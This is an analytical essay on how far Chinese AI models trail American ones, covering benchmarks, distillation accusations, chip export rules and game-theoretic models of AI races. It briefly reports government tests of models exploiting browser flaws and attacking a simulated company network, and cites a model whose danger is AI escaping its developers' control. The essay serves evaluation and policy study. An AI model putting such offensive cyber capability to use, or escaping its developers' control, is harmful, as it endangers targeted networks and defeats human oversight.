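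Kimi K3, the newest Chinese model, did worse in a second study that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for steps such as making the browser crash, and full credit for running its own code on the target. The best American models earned full credit on 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 on none. K3 still scored 32% overall from partial credit, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

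The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, whereas the two most capable American models managed it six and seven times.

The two studies don't conflict, because AISI matched Chinese models to older American ones, while the joint assessment compared K3 with the newest, which had recently improved a great deal. The joint assessment doesn't give a gap in months, and its testers call it preliminary. Its overall cyber score for K3 is based only on the browser test, and its simulated network has no active defenders. Even so, K3's single complete success shows that a model several months behind can already be dangerous to a small, badly protected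 network.

### Reasons to doubt the figures

Developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, of which 24 tested vision or agentic work, by scaling01's count. None tested cyber skills or very long documents. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12. The American models' scores may also understate their abilities, because Fable 5 sometimes passes a request to another model and GPT-5.6 Sol has safeguards that restrict some answers. For the joint assessment, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards.

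CAISI has an interest in finding that China remains well behind, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also runs the export controls. Outsiders cannot check its private tests, and it estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking challenges from only some of those challenges. It also limited how much text each model could generate, which could lower the score of a model that needs more steps to reach an answer.

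But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it repeated one of DeepSeek's own results to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch, which is not part of the government, found a similar gap. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, has almost the same ECI score as GPT-5, released exactly eight months earlier.

A more serious problem is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored two points higher on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed American models by five months on the ECI. CAISI describes V4 Pro only as the best Chinese model it had tested. Eight months is therefore a fair estimate of V4 Pro's lag, but probably too long for China as a whole.

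Comparing release dates may understate the American lead, because American companies have models they haven't yet released. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese companies also take time to release a finished model, so only the difference between the two delays should count towards the lead. Scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in America might add about a month.

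A hidden model doesn't necessarily change the backward-looking gap. Mythos didn't affect Kimi K3's lag, because K3 was far less capable than Mythos and matched an older model. When a Chinese model catches up with Mythos, its measured lag will depend on whether one counts from February or April.

### Closing, steady or growing

The gap narrowed from over a year at its widest to about half a year or less between 2023 and early 2025. Since then, it has moved up and down without a clear trend on the broadest measure. Kimi K2 Thinking came almost seven months after the first American model at its level on the ECI, Kimi K2.6 five months after, and Kimi K3 about five. Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. CAISI's trend lines for the two countries stay roughly eight months apart. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other organisations'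 data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

Claims that China had almost caught up in the summer of 2026 relied heavily on public tests and on coding. In July, scaling01 extended the trends on both indices and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on the ECI. The 2027 forecast looks much weaker now that a version of the same index with mostly private tests shows a gap four times as wide. Chinese models' improvement in cyber skills up to July is harder to dismiss.

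There are also signs that the gap has started to grow. Mozilla estimated it at three to six months in September, but Tom's Hardware reports fears that it could reach nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Fable 5.2's jump in November is consistent with a growing gap, but one release can't establish a trend, and the gap always looks widest just after an American company moves ahead.

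As of early December 2026, Chinese models probably trail American ones by six or seven months on a broad range of work, with a smaller gap in everyday coding and a larger one in the hardest science and cyber tasks. The gap in months has been steady, but it amounts to a large difference in capability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months, so a model from a developer six months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long. If no Chinese model matches Fable 5.2 by the summer of 2027, the gap will have grown beyond its usual range.

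## Why the gap has stayed at months

American developers have so much more compute that Chinese models ought to be further behind than they are. ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants tighter chip controls, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about seven months, and IFP thinks distillation has let Chinese developers make up roughly 6.5 months.

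### What the estimate assumes

IFP's reasoning depends on multiples of compute. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling brings the same progress, one doubling is worth 3.25 months. An advantage of *r* times then gives a lead of:

3.25 × log₂ *r* months

On this scale, distillation's 6.5 months equal two doublings. This matches 80,000 Hours' comparison of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

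The result depends a lot on whose compute is compared. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a tenfold compute gap between the leading companies and their poorer rivals. The table applies the formula to these figures and to the largest training runs of 2025.

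| Comparison | American advantage | Lead it implies |
|---|---|---|
| National shares of high-end compute | 5.3 times | 7.8 months |
| Leading companies and poorer rivals | 10 times | 10.8 months |
| Top developers, by IFP's count | 16 times | 13 months |
| Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max training runs | 33 times | 16.4 months |

The national shares would imply that compute explains almost the whole gap and distillation explains little of it. IFP's comparison is probably better, because national totals include chips that never train a frontier model. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also notes that both countries divide their chips among many AI companies and other uses.

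The distillation half of the estimate is less well supported. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's experiments in making smaller models from R1, and ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce. The estimate's match with the measured gap is also weak evidence, because it leaves out anything else that might help Chinese developers. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, also estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But he wrote *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* for IFP with Fist and colleagues, so his estimate may not be independent.

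### Repeating a known result

Repeating a result costs less than achieving it first. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60x per year*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the cost of reaching a level someone has already reached may fall 60-fold in a year. Its readers dispute this figure. Part of the data implies a 16- to 26-fold fall, and one participant in the discussion thinks 60-fold is too high but 3-fold is too low.

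A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and no prospect of more, would match the leader's model after about eight months if the compute needed to train an equivalent model fell 60-fold a year, after a year if it fell 16-fold, and after two and a half years if it fell 3-fold. The wait would be shorter if the developer's own compute grew. Some of the fall in required compute comes from distillation, so the effects of the two can't simply be added together.

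Epoch AI gives examples of how quickly others can reproduce a breakthrough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, though little information about it was public. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months. DeepSeek may have trained its reasoning model, R1, with a tenth of the compute used for o1, but Epoch's figure for o1 is a guess.

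Epoch still doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute. Even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what other developers have found.

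ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" to "distillation", as when a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A follower can also wait for prices to fall before buying the kinds of datasets and practice tasks that American companies paid a premium for. Nobody has measured how much this saves, but it is a reason to think Chinese companies gain more than 6.5 months from following.

### Efficient design

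Chinese developers have also had good ideas of their own. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded that DeepSeek's innovations were real and that some were "genuinely new", as Fortune (2025) reported. One innovation, multi-head latent attention, compresses what a model has to keep in memory about the text it has already read. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to a House committee that distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to published papers that American researchers recognise as original.

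Efficiency explains how DeepSeek could build a good model with few chips. It doesn't explain as well why the gap is so small, because American developers can read the same papers and use the same methods. They can also run more experiments to find their own methods, and they pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living. Epoch concludes that original research probably favours the companies with more compute.

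### Distillation

American companies now use more than half their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems and learns from its successes. This trial and error takes a lot of compute, and a developer can skip some of it by training on a stronger model's answers. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a much stronger model.

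Distillation copies some abilities better than others, though. R1 scored 97% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 80% on the harder AIME. The smallest model that DeepSeek distilled from it scored 84% and 29%. Epoch's best guess is that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

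Anthropic has made three sets of accusations against Chinese companies in 2026. The counts come from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026), Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026), Hindustan Times and 80,000 Hours. The June and September counts may overlap.

| Month | Accused company | Exchanges or messages with Claude |
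|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | Nearly 29 million, April to June |
| September | Five companies together | Over 180 million in five months |
| September | Alibaba alone | Over 151 million in three months |

Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid distillation. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and others in a February memo to a House committee.

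Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when the newspaper reported the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. A centre at Fudan University writes of a "so-called" risk and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about Chinese distillation through a body they set up for safety research.

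Moonshot responded to a White House accusation about Kimi K3 by saying that Claude Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, too little time to train such a model. The White House published no proof, according to the blog post *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. Moonshot's response is a good one if the charge is that it built K3 from Fable 5 from the start, but it doesn't rule out a late round of training on Fable 5's answers or the use of older Claude models.

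Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on China, but there are some signs from elsewhere. Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, though they could have learned that from text on the web. Stronger evidence comes from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade his AI division to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese press account in which he said that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance overtake.

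Anthropic says early evidence suggests its latest defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects some distillers to find ways around them. Chinese developers can also learn from each other's models. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so what one company has already taken from Claude can still spread to the others.

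### Chips at home and abroad

Domestic chips explain little of why Chinese models have stayed close to Western ones so far. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has a top speed of 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, against 50 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware, so it would take 25 of them to match one Rubin's top speed. Huawei also depends on foreign memory. Only about 16% of its AI chips this year use memory made in China, according to 80,000 Hours. DeepSeek is moving its software to Ascend chips anyway. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese hardware is catching up, though from well behind.

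80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute at the end of 2027. Chinese companies have bought some of these chips legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that fall just under the export limits, and smugglers have brought in others. But the largest source is renting Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres, which the export controls did not cover. Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle, ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, and most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore.

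RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hurt a whole industry more than they hurt any one training run. A company short of chips can still put most of the chips it has into one model, but this leaves fewer for experiments and for serving customers. A severe shortage may therefore not be obvious from its best model's scores. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. If so, the two causes depend on each other, and IFP's method of subtracting one from the other is too simple.

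### The rule of 16 November

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting computing power, due to take effect three days later. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of compute. Officials will decide applications case by case. Almost any shipment of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also needs a licence, though American companies that report on the chips' use are exempt. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre.

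The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, 750 H100s would take about five months to train R1, which Epoch AI estimates required 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and about 19 months to train Qwen3-Max. A developer within the limit could therefore train useful models, but not models at today's frontier. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which are a large part of what ByteDance and Alibaba do.

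Reports of harm to Chinese developers came quickly. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed its planned releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that Asian data centres now had spare capacity. This evidence is thin because it concerns one developer, and because data centres with Chinese customers have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence, though some may have cut those customers off early.

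If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to say why, because their developers lost rented chips and much of their access to American models' reasoning within a few months of each other. As a rough estimate based on IFP's scale, the lead would grow by 3.25 months if the rule halved the compute that Chinese developers can use, and by 6.5 months if distillation ended. Both changes together would bring the lead to about 16 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

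### Why Chinese companies give their models away

A developer that is short of chips has good reason to publish its weights, because other people then supply the chips to run the model. Foreign customers can also use it without sending their data to China. When DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, began to publish weights too. According to Luong, open models also benefit China by letting its factories use AI without the newest chips, and the factories produce data that companies can use to improve the models.

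The policy has done more to attract users than to earn revenue. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open models from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. That figure is about a year older, so their share may have fallen since.

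Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers keep up as a group, because each can build on the others' work, though Americans can do the same. The largest models are less open in practice. Kimi K3 needs so much memory that most users have to use it through a cloud service, and CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* notes that almost all the chips able to run it come from American firms. Alibaba has not released the weights of its largest Qwen 4 model. If more companies withhold their weights, they may keep more of the revenue, but they will also have to find more chips.

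### Whether a slower leader slows the follower

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest asking what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers can do with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from America. Distillation, copied methods and second-hand training data all depend on American companies going on producing something new. Chinese researchers' own ideas and Huawei's chips don't. Rented and smuggled American chips don't either, because they work just as well if American developers stop. A pause that left American companies with unused chips might even make compute cheaper for the Chinese, unless export controls held.

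IFP's figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without copying, their own work makes a month of progress every month, and copying always halves the gap. They are then 6.5 months behind. If American developers stop for *p* months, the lead shrinks to (13 − *p*) ÷ 2, so each month of pause shortens the lead by half a month.

Copying might instead give Chinese developers a fixed boost of 6.5 months for as long as there is a better American model to learn from. They would then close the gap at full speed in 6.5 months, after which copying would give them no further help.

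| Length of American pause | Lead left if copying closes half the gap | Lead left if copying gives a fixed boost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 9 months | 2 months | None |
| 13 months | None | None |

In both cases, Chinese developers need 13 months to overtake because they have to do it with their own work, as Zhang Yiming pointed out about copying Claude. The simple count has China drawing level after about seven months and then passing. This is too pessimistic about overtaking, but it may be right about how fast the lead shrinks at first. During a three-month pause, Chinese developers would still have months of better American models to learn from, so the right-hand column is probably more accurate for short pauses.

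The difference is large for a longer slowdown. If American developers worked at half speed, Chinese developers would catch up after 13 months with a fixed boost, and the Americans would have gained 6.5 months for safety work. If copying instead closes half the gap, the lead would last 26 months and the Americans would gain 13, the low end of what Amodei thinks the work needs.

Both versions could be too hopeful. CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in the gains from each generation of American models they distil. A model that had caught up by copying could also help its developers with research, as MiniMax claims its M2.7 already does, and they might then pass the Americans sooner. Beijing might also invest much more once it saw a chance to lead. But Chinese developers would have fewer American ideas to borrow, so their own work would probably slow too. There has been no industry-wide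 American pause to test any of this.

According to ChinaTalk, American companies that slow down by giving up some of their chips lose less of their lead than one might expect, because each step in capability takes several times more compute than the last. On IFP's scale, American developers that gave up half their compute would eventually lose 3.25 months of lead.

Limiting chips would let a pause last longer, but blocking distillation would not. If American companies stopped all copying of their models, their lead would eventually grow to 13 months, but Chinese progress would no longer depend on theirs, so a pause would shrink the lead by a full month for every month it lasted. Chinese developers would still catch up after 13 months, and could still overtake no sooner than before. Chip controls have a different effect because they slow the work that Chinese developers do for themselves.

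## What formal models of AI races predict

A rival chooses its own pace, and its choice may depend on what the leader does. Game theorists model such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of decisions in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Nobody has tested these models against a real AI race, so their numbers are only consequences of their assumptions.

### Spending a lead on safety

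Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which teams can move faster by skimping on precautions. Three quantities matter:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI.
- The safety level, *s*, runs from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival winning. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

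The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of at most *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most that much to it. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), which is the leader's chance of success multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The laggard is content to stay behind as long as:

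*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ ÷ *e*

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, which matches the formula in the paper. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

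Capability and safety share a scale, so a lead of 0.3 is 30% of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions take twelve months, a six-month lead counts as 0.5. At an enmity of 1, the leader spends only its six-month lead on safety and runs a 50% risk. At an enmity of 0.5, it can spend all twelve months, because the laggard would rather lose to a safe leader than win with an unsafe system. Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead therefore corresponds to maximum enmity.

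Enmity in this model is how much worse losing is than winning, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. A government might value its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. Losing would then be one point worse than winning and a disaster ten points worse, so its enmity would be 0.1. A government that comes to see a disaster as much worse than defeat will take fewer risks, even if it likes its rival no better than before.

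### More teams and more information

The paper also calculates the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases, and its last three columns give the chance of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
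|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is public, for example, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than the only two teams in a race. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five is rarely weak.

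Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when teams don't even know their own capability. A team without this knowledge has to choose one safety level for every situation, whereas a leader that finds a rival close behind gives up nearly all its precautions. Compared with teams knowing only their own capability, knowing everyone's is safer in the third and fourth rows and more dangerous in the last.

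In this model, even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) instead varies how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Races in which it improves the chance greatly are called decisive, and more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically reduce safety in order to win if they are close. On balance, races are less risky when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is very decisive.

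Misjudging a rival can also be dangerous. The published version of the paper cites earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival puts too much effort into capability and so takes more risk than it would if it knew the truth. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear of a German one.

### A rival close enough to gamble

A laggard may be most dangerous when it is some way behind but still has a realistic chance of winning. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, build a powerful version that it understands poorly, or build a weaker version that it understands better. Building the powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt its rival as well as itself.

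If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a wide gap is safer than a close race. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will cut corners because it has no other way to win, and the risk falls when it catches up. Hatz's review cites this paper for the danger of closely matched competitors, but in the model that danger depends on how hostile the states are and how far behind the laggard is.

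This complicates the safety argument for a larger American lead. The new rule on rented chips and the end of distillation might together widen the gap from about six or seven months to about 16. The wider gap makes a disaster less likely if China gives up when it falls further behind, but it could lead China to take more risks if it is hostile and still thinks it can win. The model doesn't measure the gap in months, so it can't be used to predict which effect a 16-month gap would have.

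In the same model, safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state uses a weak system with a 2% risk of disaster because the powerful one has a 30% risk. If researchers cut the powerful system's risk to 15%, the state may switch to it, raising the actual risk from 2% to 15%. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always help, because states are already using the most dangerous version and can't switch to a more dangerous one. That level is lower when hostility is higher.

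*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer, but when supremacy is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. This is plausible because a leader with a tiny lead has little to share, and a laggard far behind has little to give up.

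### When danger makes rivals slow down

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how rivals might keep to a slower pace once they had agreed on it, which the models above do not explain. Two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing flat out, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm goes beyond the limit that safety knowledge allows. Both firms then face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β.

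The simplest case has both firms level at the safe limit and a constant hazard λ above it. If they both race, their profits grow at α − β. If they both keep to speed *g*, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they avoid the hazard. They are therefore better off pacing together when:

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

But a firm may expect its rival to race whatever it does. A leader that slows to speed *g* on its own gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, and the rival's progress goes on hurting it as before. It will slow down alone only if:

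λ > (1 − *g*)α

In one example, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which makes the two thresholds 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard beyond the safe limit | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The firms race |
| 0.5 to 1 | The firms race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not |

The middle row is a version of the trust dilemma. In the example, the hazard is equivalent to a constant 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. For each unit of initial profit, a firm gets 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing. But a slight leader that slows down alone, and has to race again once its rival catches up, gets only 0.340. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither gains by slowing down first unless it expects the other to follow.

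Firms are more careful when the technology is more dangerous, but a low hazard doesn't make the outcome safe. Firms that race forever under a constant hazard will eventually face a disaster. They accept this because they value early profits more than distant ones.

Faster safety research encourages pacing in this model because it raises the speed at which firms can advance safely, so they gain less by racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 becomes high enough to make pacing possible. Stafford and colleagues found that safety research could instead discourage restraint by making a dangerous technology more attractive to use. Safety research is therefore more likely to encourage restraint if it sets the pace of development than if it only makes a reckless choice less likely to go wrong.

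How early the firms start pacing also matters. If capability is already far beyond the safe limit, a leader may keep racing even when pacing would otherwise be an equilibrium, because safety knowledge would take a long time to catch up and the existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. This supports Amodei's wish to start slowing before models reach critical levels.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model, after a delay of *L*. A firm that had promised to pace could race in secret during that time and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival could respond. If the hazard is above the upper threshold, pacing can survive any delay. If it is below the lower threshold, pacing fails even with no delay. Between the two thresholds, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough.

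With the numbers above and a constant hazard, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. In one unit of time, a racing firm would multiply its profit about sevenfold if its rival stood still. Rivals therefore need to see each other's work soonest when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A delay like that could matter a great deal to a cautious agreement.

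### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up the most dangerous period, which runs from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main case, three companies each spend 5% of their compute on safety and choose how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at one company ruins all three, and the company that finishes first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize.

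When the companies race, each spends half its compute on research, and the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut research to 0.06% of compute, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

The 18 months and the 75% are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then adjusts how strongly the prize rewards speed until racing companies choose to spend half their compute on research. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on the assumption that compute doubles every six months, however little of it the companies use for research. Over 69 months, compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold, which is how the companies could finish while using such a tiny share of it for research. Real companies might not buy that many chips if a rule stopped them from building better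 models. The 51-month difference is best read as a sign that competition can matter a great deal, not as a forecast.

The reasons for racing are easier to see from one company's choice about a month of delay. If all three companies delayed by a month, the total hazard would fall by an amount *V*. If only one delays, it falls by a third of *V*, because the other two are still going at full speed. The company that delays also loses 0.25% of its payoff because profits come later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. It therefore accepts the delay only if:

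*V* ÷ 3 ≥ 0.25% + 2.5%, or *V* ≥ 8.25%

A rule shared by all companies eliminates *V* without changing any company's chance of winning the prize, so a delay is worthwhile whenever *V* is at least 0.25%. For a racing company, the threshold is 33 times as high.

The prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so there is no single way to divide the problem between them. If the prize no longer rewarded speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If each company instead took full account of the danger it created but still competed for the prize, the chance would fall to 33%. The table shows how much of the difference between racing and a common rule Gan attributes to the contest for the prize.

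| Method | If racing has a 75% chance of catastrophe | If racing has a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the contest first | 91% | 69% |
| Remove the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Competition looks like the main cause of risk when the danger is very high, but when the danger is lower, the shared danger matters slightly more on average. A policy that addressed only one of the two would still remove much of the risk.

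One company's restraint reduces the risk far less than a rule that applies to all three. If one company cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve. On these figures, promises like Anthropic's would reduce the danger, but most of it would remain unless competitors made and kept similar promises.

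Using more compute for safety helps less when companies are racing, for a similar reason. If every company used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, racing companies would raise their research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the chance would be 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord, which asks companies for safety audits but does not limit their speed, would not slow a race.

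In the model, if all three companies published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, without anyone forcing them to. None could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help a company win the prize. Each company's research would also move all three forward, so each would have to weigh the whole danger instead of a third of it.

That is only a weak argument for open-weight models as they exist today. Developers publish the finished model, often without the data and methods behind it, and only after a period in which they are ahead. Gan also treats the danger as AI escaping its developers' control, which leaves out terrorists who might use what the companies published. Gan's model also doesn't include foreign competitors, who could read the same material.

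China's absence also matters for the common rule, because a Chinese developer would have ample time to overtake American companies if they alone took 51 extra months. Gan tests another rule that can delay the companies by at most 12 months, close to the 13 months that IFP's figures suggest Chinese developers might need to overtake a paused American industry. Under this rule, the companies would take 30 months and face a 47% chance of catastrophe. It would remove 28 percentage points of risk, compared with 69 for the unrestricted rule. An American rule could therefore reduce risk substantially by itself, but most of the possible reduction would require China to slow down too.

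### A race or a moratorium

Governments may face a cruder choice than companies do, between letting development continue and stopping it. Roussel and colleagues model two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that the winner has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence if it raced and no chance if it paused. The result depends mainly on *C*, the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely.

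The table applies their formulas to states that assign zero value to losing and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. In the last column, one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice.

| *C* | Equal states | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses, laggard races |
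| 3.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

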